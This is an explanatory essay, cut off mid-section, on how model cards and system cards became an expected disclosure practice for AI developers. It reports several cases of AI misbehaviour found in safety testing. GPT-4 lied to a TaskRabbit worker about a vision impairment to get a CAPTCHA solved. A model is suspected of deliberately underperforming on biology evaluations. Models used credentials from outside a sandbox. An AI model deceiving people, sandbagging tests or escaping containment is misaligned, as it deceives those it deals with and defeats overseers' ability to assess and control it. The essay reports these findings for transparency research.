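# Model cards and system cards: how publishing safety documents became expected of AI developers

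## What model cards and system cards are, and when a practice counts as a norm

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a trained model to explain what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limitations are. A system card is a longer report that also covers the safeguards and the product built around the model. It usually includes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a sheet of one or two pages, while the reports now published with the most capable models can be several hundred pages long. For most of the years since 2018, no law required developers to write one.

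A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted on example data until the program that uses them produces useful text, images or code. A model is released when people outside the company can first use it, whether in an app, through a connection for programmers (an API) or, with an open-weight model, by downloading the parameters. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their release, though developers and laws define that threshold differently.

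An evaluation is a test with a defined task and a score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model, the developer Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Red-teaming is more improvised. Researchers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions, as Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

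A safeguard is anything a developer adds to limit the harm a model can do in use. Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards. In Fable, screening programs block most biology research tasks and high-risk security tasks, and an older model answers those requests instead.

### Four documents with overlapping names

A **model card** describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A **system card** covers the model, its filters and monitoring, and the product that customers use. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis and wheels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* defines a system card more practically, as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce a model's safety risks before deployment.

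A **technical report** is a research document for engineers. It mainly explains how the developer built the model and how well the model scores on standard tests of ability. Some technical reports have a safety chapter, which is one reason people mistake them for system cards.

A **safety framework** is a developer's standing policy, applied across its models, on which risks to test for and what to do at each level of risk; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's framework, for example, distinguishes a capability level CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic applies those levels to that model and concludes that it belongs at CB-1 and has not reached CB-2. Readers need the card to learn the result, and may need the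 framework to learn what would have followed from a different one.

Developers use the names loosely, sometimes even within one document. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models that can serve the same purpose as the "system cards" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note, and Meta, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out, used "system card" for 22 explanations of the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as the ranking of posts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for an image classifier alongside system cards and several addenda. In the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it replaced "model card" with "system card" on page 13, but four days later it refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". The contents of these documents matter more than their names, and "safety report" is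 a convenient general term for any of them that gives the results of safety tests on a particular release.

### Inside a current system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's flagship model, is a good example of a long system card. The online version begins with a change log. Within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, clarified the limits of its alignment tests, and added appendices on two further models and a line of always-on agents. Because a card like this changes after publication, a critic has to say which version they read.

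Section 1 is a seven-point summary. In it, OpenAI states that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Section 2 covers training data and methods in about a page. Section 3 covers OpenAI's internal use of the model and the controls on it, such as encryption of the stored model and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop a job.

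The next four sections concern ordinary use:

- **Model safety (section 4).** OpenAI measures how often the model responds safely to harmful requests, with separate tests for users under 18 and for tasks in which the model acts through other software. The company took difficult cases from real traffic and ran most of these tests without the product's outer safeguards, so the error rates do not estimate how often things go wrong in daily use.
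- **Robustness (section 5).** The subject is deliberate attack, either by jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals) or by prompt injection (instructions planted in, say, a web page that the model will read). In OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, the defence rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.
- **Health (section 6).** OpenAI scores answers to medical questions and conversations with simulated users about mental health.
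- **Hallucinations (section 7).** These are false statements that a model presents as fact, and OpenAI tests for them on cases that users had flagged.

Section 8, on alignment, tests whether the model stays within its instructions when nobody is attacking it. One test gives the model a broken search tool to see whether it admits the failure. Another replays more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Section 9 covers monitorability, the chance of catching misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. These two sections fill about fifty of the first seventy pages, so by page count, at least, the document is very different from a label that tells customers what a product is good for.

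Section 10, "Preparedness", contains the dangerous-capability evaluations, which determine where the model falls in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, divides this material into biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (the ability to contribute to AI research), safeguards, and threat modelling (working out how harm could come about). OpenAI also moved this part forward in that card, to just after the introductory material. No standard fixes the order or the contents, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that this makes products hard to compare.

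The developer runs most of the tests. The Astra card includes labelled contributions from outsiders: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on alignment and monitorability; the research group Apollo Research on alignment; and the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection. The institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic before release. Still, Kumari observes that companies do much of the testing internally.

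Outside tests can give different results from a developer's own. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that results on OpenAI's own biology tests had barely changed since the previous model, with a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for the Critical level above it. Two outside testersaw something different, as Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed. Anthropic has raised a related concern about its own models. It reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

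Few people read such a document from end to end. Journalists look for risk levels and striking results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the larger GPT-6.2 model had managed to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat have in mind business customers, who must judge the risk of building on somebody else's system. Publishing a card also lets specialists dispute its conclusions in detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but rejected the company's finding that it had not crossed a separate threshold on autonomy. He cited METR's estimate that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, although that estimate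 concerned a different internal model.

### When a practice is a norm

Writing such a report takes staff time, and the results can embarrass the company that publishes them. A company might do it anyway for several reasons, one of which is that a norm has formed.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an influential account of social norms. As Bicchieri and Sontuoso summarise it in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, people prefer to conform to a social norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The *empirical expectation* is that other people will follow the rule, and the *normative expectation* is that other people think one ought to follow it. In one version of the definition, people also believe that others may punish a breach. Someone who stops believing that others comply, or that others think people should, no longer has the same reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia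 of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a related view of norms as self-fulfilling expectations, in which the behaviour that people expect of each other reinforces the expectation.

Bicchieri applies the idea to situations in which everyone gains from cooperation but each has a reason to hold back. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to publish their safety tests. In this invented example, each gets a benefit of 3 from shared knowledge and public trust if both publish, and each gets 1 if neither does. If only one publishes, it gets 0 and the silent developer gets 4, because the silent one learns from its rival and reveals nothing. Each developer is therefore better off staying silent, whatever the other does. Now suppose that a silent developer loses 2 in reputation, but only when its rival has published and the omission stands out. It then gets 2 instead of 4, so a developer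 does better to publish if its rival publishes, but still does better to stay silent if its rival stays silent. Both publishing and both staying silent are now stable outcomes, and which one the developers end up in depends on what each expects of the other. A norm of this kind can hold for years and then collapse quickly if enough developers skip a report without consequences.

Companies have no beliefs of their own, so the expectations in question are those of the people who decide what to publish. Outsiders cannot observe these directly. They can look for three signs:

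1. **Most peers comply.** An expectation that others will publish would not last long if they visibly did not.
2. **Those who do not comply offer excuses.** A developer that explains that a release is only a preview, or that the report is on its way, behaves as though it owes somebody an explanation.
3. **Others criticise them.** Criticism is direct evidence that some people think developers ought to publish, and it is also a sanction, in the broad sense of any cost for breaking a norm, from bad press to lost trust.

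There is some evidence that developers comply. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards for easier comparison, indexes 28 of them from nine developers, dated April 2025 to September 2026. Nine are from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, and the rest come from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Because the index covers only existing cards, it can't show how many releases came without one, and it provides little evidence of quality. Whether the practice counts as a norm also depends on which developers are considered, since it can be a norm among a dozen frontier developers even if almost everyone else is indifferent to it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report incomplete documentation for more than half of the entries on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can post a model.

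Developers might publish safety reports out of habit, as marketing or because the law requires it, so publication alone doesn't establish that a norm exists. A company would keep up a habit even if its rivals stopped, and nobody apologises for breaking one. Companies use marketing when it sells, and a developer that leaves an unimpressive test score out of an advertisement owes no one a reason. Safety reports are harder to classify, because a report that openly admits a model's flaws may still win customers. The excuses developers make for not publishing, and the criticism they receive, are therefore better evidence of a norm than the number of cards. A law differs from a norm because an authority can penalise those who break it, and it binds a company whether or not its competitors obey. The public pledges that developers made to governments from 2023 onward fall between the two, since they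 are written promises without a legal penalty. Once a law requires a report, publishing it on time is only weak evidence of a norm, so disputes from before the laws took effect are more informative.

| Date | Case | The point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | The model card proposal and its spread through Hugging Face | How a research idea found users |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | The change from model card to safety report |
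| March–April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | A report that came after the release |
| From April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and the Pro models (OpenAI) | Which releases need a card |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | A launch without a safety report |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | A 244-page card, and how much detail is enough |
| 2025–2026 | California's SB 53 and the European code of practice | The move from expectation to law |

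## The 2019 proposal and its spread through Hugging Face

The model card began as a response to errors discovered only after companies had deployed their models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) pointed to systems for face detection, criminal justice and screening online comments, whose faults became known when the people they harmed reported them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. One of those researchers, Timnit Gebru, was also one of the paper's nine authors, eight of whom then worked at Google. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it the following January at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta.

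Anyone who wanted to use someone else's model had no good way to foresee such errors. Any documentation the developer supplied contained very little about how well the model worked, or for whom. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a short record of this information, and they looked to older industries for precedents. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets with results under different test conditions. Crash testers began to use dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug trial results by age, race and gender.

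These precedents support disaggregated evaluation, in which a developer reports results for each group separately. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for *intersectional* results, which cover two or more characteristics at once, and illustrated the need for them with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many women and many Black people, so the judges concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers, so a Black woman had no chance of a job. A model can likewise do well in separate tests by gender and race and still fail on people who belong to both disadvantaged groups.

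### The nine sections

The proposed card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for the toxicity classifier in Perspective. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective to help websites moderate discussions by scoring how likely readers are to find a comment toxic.

| Section | What belongs in it | Entry for the toxicity classifier |
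|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact address | A convolutional neural network, Jigsaw, 2017 |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Support for human moderators and comment authors; no fully automated moderation |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
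| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | How well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments for each group |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Artificial sentences made from templates, with different identity words in each |
| Training data | The same detail as for the test data, where possible | Proprietary; includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* |
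| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination | Charts for versions 1 and 5 of the classifier |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | No use of a commenter's history, for privacy reasons |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests worth running | The artificial sentences cover only a small set of comments |

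Mitchell and colleagues limited the card to one or two pages and wrote that it should not force a developer to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also accepted that details of the training data might have to stay private, and the toxicity card uses that exception. A company could therefore adopt the format without telling its competitors anything valuable. It could also leave out most of how a model was made and still have a complete card by the proposal's standard.

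Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing in addition to cards. They assumed that the developer had already reviewed the model and decided that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks, so the card's purpose was to inform users about a release. The dangerous-capability tests that these documents began to include with GPT-4 address the earlier question of whether a model is safe enough to release.

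### What the smile detector's average hid

The smile detector takes a photograph of a face and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a smile. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with labels for gender and age group, and reported four kinds of error:

- the **false positive rate**, the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling;
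- the **false negative rate**, the share of smiling faces that it misses;
- the **false discovery rate**, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- the **false omission rate**, the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At the 0.5 threshold, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. A developer who read only those figures would expect the model to be wrong 4% to 14% of the time, whichever type of error mattered for the product.

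The breakdown by group showed a much higher false discovery rate among older men than in any other group, which means that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, which means that the model missed more of their real smiles. The high false discovery rate for older men appears only when the results are broken down by both age and gender, and an overall score would have shown neither problem.

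An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 show older men, 20 of them smiling, and 900 show other people, 450 of them smiling. In both groups, the model labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiles. It therefore labels 476 photographs as smiling, and 53 of those labels (11%) are wrong. For older men alone, 8 of 26 labels (31%) are wrong. The average is inside the range in the paper, yet an app that relied on the model would misjudge almost a third of the older men it called happy. The whole gap comes from how rarely the older men smile, because the model's false positive and false negative rates are the same for both groups. Reporting several measures is useful because one alone can mislead readers about the cause.

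Based on the smile detector's results, Mitchell and colleagues judged it most useful where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, as in an app that picks out fun moments. They suggested further training on images of older men, and the card warns against using the model to detect emotion. The public dataset had no labels for race or skin type, so they could not fill in those results on the card. This gap is awkward given the proposal's origins, because it meant they could not run the test that had exposed flaws in the face recognition systems.

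The toxicity classifier had already drawn bad press before it got a model card. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that it rated "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases but scored "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words, and that the model had learned the association. In a separate test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that a polite sentence scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man".

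In the card, version 1 performs poorly on comments with the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5, after corrections by the Perspective team, treats the groups more equally. Mitchell and colleagues argued that teams who make a card part of every launch may find such biases earlier. That is plausible, since filling in the section requires testing the model by group, but they wrote their example card after the corrections had been made. By August 2019 a company could also respond to criticism by pointing to model cards. When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias in Perspective, Jigsaw's Keyserling cited them as part of a technique for reducing bias, although a card only records bias and removing it requires retraining the model.

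### Google's own cards and its toolkit

Google began to publish cards for its own models. Its *Face Detection* card covers a model that finds faces in images without identifying anyone, and it follows the 2019 proposal closely. Paid annotators labelled the test faces by perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age. Google then measured *recall*, the share of faces the model finds, for each group, and the gaps between groups were below 3%. Google also warned that the model might miss faces that are distant, blurred, badly lit or turned away, and that it was not suitable for estimating crowd size. Readers could download the raw results and try the model on their own photographs.

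The writer's choice of words matters even in a card as careful as this one. Google calls the demographic gaps "relatively small" but says that recall varies "significantly" with the size of the face, although the two spreads are about equally wide. One chart of recall by face size has values from 0.91 to 0.94. Readers who have the raw numbers can notice this inconsistency, which is an argument for publishing them.

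Fang and Miao (2020) wrote in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* that model cards took "substantial time and effort" to make, often with a detailed evaluation of both data and performance. Google's MediaPipe team, which makes computer vision models, had written one for each of its open-source models. The toolkit that Fang and Miao announced in July 2020 automated part of the work. If a developer built a model with Google's TensorFlow Extended software, the toolkit read the stored records of that process and filled in performance statistics and the distribution of classes in the data. It could also draw charts for subsets of the data on which the model did worse.

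A person still had to write the intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations, because these depend on judgement and on knowing what customers might do with the model. The toolkit made cards easier to format but did little to reduce the work of testing. *Getting Started with Model Cards*, a short account by practitioners who wrote cards for medical imaging and credit default models, treats the time and resources needed for the experiments as an open question for wide adoption.

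### The default page on Hugging Face

The model card reached most of its users through Hugging Face. Other documentation formats existed, including IBM's FactSheets, which describe a whole AI system, but *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) attributes the model card's popularity among practitioners to Hugging Face's adoption of it. Each model on the site has its own repository, and the site treats a text file called README.md as the card and shows it as the repository's front page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the format as a header of machine-readable metadata followed by ordinary text. The standard template has an optional section for bias, risks and limitations.

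A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face has a model card page to fill in, and visitors will notice if it is blank. This creates much weaker pressure than a rule would, but it also influences developers who have never heard of the 2019 proposal.

In the largest detailed survey of model cards on Hugging Face, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which does not match those counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team counted any README.md file as a card, however short, and used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

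| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had trained the model, which is what another engineer needs to reuse it. Fewer than one in five wrote about its limits. The average card had 191 words, while the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), reported that only 20% of those 100 cards contained every recommended section, and that organisations documented limitations more thoroughly than individuals did.

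Completed sections also often left out important information. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by theme. They found that 26.9% of evaluation sections presented results, usually as scores for the whole test set, the kind of average that the 2019 proposal had warned about. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, and 8.1% described misuse or unsuitable applications. In the top 100, 89.2% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. A disclaimer protects the developer even if nobody has tested the model, so it is weak evidence of care.

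Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 came word for word from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card, so most of these developers had disclosed their carbon emissions without deciding to. Sections on training and environmental impact became more common over time, while the others became rarer. The number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks, so part of that decline may reflect the arrival of many newcomers with small projects. Liang and colleagues accounted for the type of model, but that would not rule out a change in who was uploading.

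### Whether a card brings in users

If a good card attracted users, developers would have a commercial reason to write one, and a norm would be less necessary to explain the practice. Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed cards attracted users. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took an average of 40 minutes to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week, and left 92 similar models unchanged for comparison.

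They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, each as a share of the model's earlier level. The method is called difference-in-differences:

*effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)*

Subtracting the change in the comparison models removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, which amounts to no effect.

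Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have masked an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the gain. The team called the overall effect moderate and asked for larger studies, and the abstract of the journal version no longer mentions the experiment. They declared no conflict of interest in the preprint, but disclosed in the journal version that two of them work for Hugging Face, which has an interest in well-documented models. This evidence does not settle whether model cards attract users.

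### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

By January 2026, nearly all popular models had a card of some kind. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face and found cards for 498. The fairer comparison with 2022 is the 90.5% of downloads that went to models with cards, because that year's 43% figure covered every repository on the site, including abandoned experiments.

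Safety content was less common than cards. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 75.2% of the 500 and a reference to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model, in 21.2%. They identified safety topics by keyword, and 256 models had at least one keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Because a keyword search counts passing mentions as well as test results, these figures are best read as upper limits on serious reporting. The safety sections often warned in general terms that a model may produce harmful content, without describing a test procedure or when the safeguards fail.

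In several regressions, download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much cards covered safety and governance. The developer's identity mattered far more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that the most-downloaded models had longer and fuller cards. But they compared the top 100 with tens of thousands of obscure models, while Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500 and counted only governance terms. It may well be that popular models are better documented in general, but that how much their cards cover safety depends on each company's habits.

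Model cards on Hugging Face also vary more in format than they appear to. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability (how far people can understand why the model gives a certain output). The sample was small and chosen for variety, so these rates cannot show whether cards have improved since 2022.

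Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 open and closed models on how fully public documents covered a checklist weighted towards safety. Three language models voted on whether the evidence for each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%. The exercise cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it every week, but it measures only coverage and includes no check of whether a detailed result is correct.

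Information missing from a model card is sometimes available in the documents it links to. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, searched the documentation of 26 models that can write code for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent from the people whose data was used in training, licensing, fair wages and emissions. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each aspect and had to quote a passage for every yes. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone, and 2.82 when the search included the technical papers and other documents linked from the cards.

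Hugging Face has a metadata field for carbon emissions, but none of the 26 cards used it. Yet the technical paper for OLMo 2 7B, one of the models in the study, reports emissions of about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from its main training run. Judged by the cards alone, there were 14 large declines and 7 large improvements between successive releases. When linked documents were included, there were 7 large declines and 16 large improvements. A study that reads only cards can therefore fault a developer for omitting information that is in a linked document. Even with the linked documents, working conditions, fair wages and legal employment scored at most 1.62, and for those and two similar topics, between 58% and 85% of the models had no evidence.

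### What a template can spread

A template can standardize where readers look for information and roughly what they should find there. This has some value, since a reader who finds no limitations section at least knows what is missing. Combined with software, a template can also make it common to publish data that a computer has already recorded, such as an accuracy score or the energy used in training. This part of the 2019 proposal succeeded on Hugging Face.

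The proposal's main request, test results broken down by group, has spread much less. Producing those results requires test data with the right labels, time to run the tests and a willingness to publish a bad result, none of which a form provides. In the 40 minutes spent on each card in the download experiment, one person could write a useful page about somebody else's model, but could hardly have tested how well it worked for older men. Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but fairness, explainability and user autonomy received little attention. The researchers suspect that the original framework partly explains this, because it left ethical considerations as a vague heading near the end.

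A card's advice also isn't binding. Chae and colleagues point out that 61.4% of the 500 models they studied have permissive open-source licences, which let people use and modify the model for any purpose. If a developer uses such a licence but forbids some uses in a separate policy, it probably can't enforce those restrictions. Alibaba does this with Qwen, and the Qwen cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues want developers to write limits on use into licences designed for AI models, and to use a standard safety card alongside them.

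It is doubtful that this amounts to a disclosure norm. Most popular models comply, at least in form, but a default page would produce that result even if developers felt no obligation to document their models. None of these studies looked for developers who apologise for a missing limitations section, or for users who complain about it. The closest thing to a sanction in this literature is the researchers' own criticism, which is spread across thousands of mostly obscure accounts. Critics can much more easily single out a large company that releases a famous model.

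In the original model card proposal, Mitchell and colleagues told developers to choose which groups to test based on the model's intended use. This is manageable for a smile detector, but a general-purpose language model can write software, discuss a medical symptom and explain a chemical reaction. Its developer cannot list in two pages the people and situations for which it might fail.

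## GPT-4: the model card becomes a safety report

OpenAI published its first model card in August 2019 for GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types. The *GPT-2 model card* (2019) is about 70 lines long and follows the headings of the 2019 proposal. In it, OpenAI admitted that it was hard to know which tests would reveal everything such a model could do, and asked other researchers to investigate. OpenAI advised against any use that required the text to be true, and told companies to study the relevant biases before letting people interact with the model.

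Most of the research on misuse appeared outside the model card. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and explained its decisions in blog posts. In its November 2019 post on the final version, OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI mentioned the model card in the same post, under the heading of bias, as a way to give people a sense of the problems with language models. It defended the release in the post rather than in the card, which was mainly for people who wanted to use GPT-2.

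OpenAI kept to the short format for more than two years, though it did not always publish cards promptly. An archived file list for OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020) shows no model card on 3 June, a few days after the research paper appeared, but a later copy of the repository includes one. A September 2020 card for a model that summarises text has 75 lines. In January 2022, OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) still named the 2019 proposal as its basis.

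### Two origins of the term "system card"

Meta and OpenAI both began using the term "system card" in early 2022, for different kinds of document. Meta was first, in February, with a pilot card that explained to the public how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises from the whole chain of data, model and product. A feed depends on several models and many rules, so a card for any one model would explain little about what a user sees.

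OpenAI followed in April with a document on DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into images. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, its title was "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". The term "system card" came from the file's name, system-card.md, and OpenAI used it when linking to the document in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The new name suited the content, because a description of the model alone would have left out most of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI at first opened DALL·E 2 only to a limited number of trusted users, and it relied on human monitoring and on filters for prompts and uploaded images.

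It is unclear whether OpenAI took the term "system card" from Meta in April 2022. A footnote in the following year's GPT-4 card credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and the works it cites include Meta's announcement.

OpenAI also used a different process for the DALL·E 2 document. In February 2022, before the release, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. One problem was that filtering sexual images out of the training data, which OpenAI did as a safeguard, led the model to produce fewer images of women. A 2019-style card could have recorded this as a test result, but it had no section for explaining that a safety measure had caused it.

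### Twelve risks and more than fifty testers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report (Willison, 2023, *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*). The system card begins on page 41 and fills the rest of the report, making it roughly thirty times as long as the two pages Mitchell and colleagues had allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve areas of risk. Seven were familiar from earlier models or ordinary software: hallucinations, harmful content, bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and overreliance (trusting the model too much). The other five were weapons proliferation, risky emergent behaviour such as seeking power, interactions with other systems, economic effects, and acceleration of the race between AI developers.

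OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and more than 50 took part. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that most were highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they noticed.

Their work was closer to exploration than to measurement:

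- **Weapons.** Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. Many of its answers were too vague or too inaccurate to use, though, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
- **Cybersecurity.** GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks on them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target.
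- **Chemistry with tools.** One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues, and asked for a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The model found some. When the tester ordered one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, yet the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say why.

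The best-known test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server.

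In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

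ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI reported this as a finding that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so, but ARC never had access to the version released to the public. That version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), which might have improved its performance. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests with the final version and with fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without them.

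### The reasons for release

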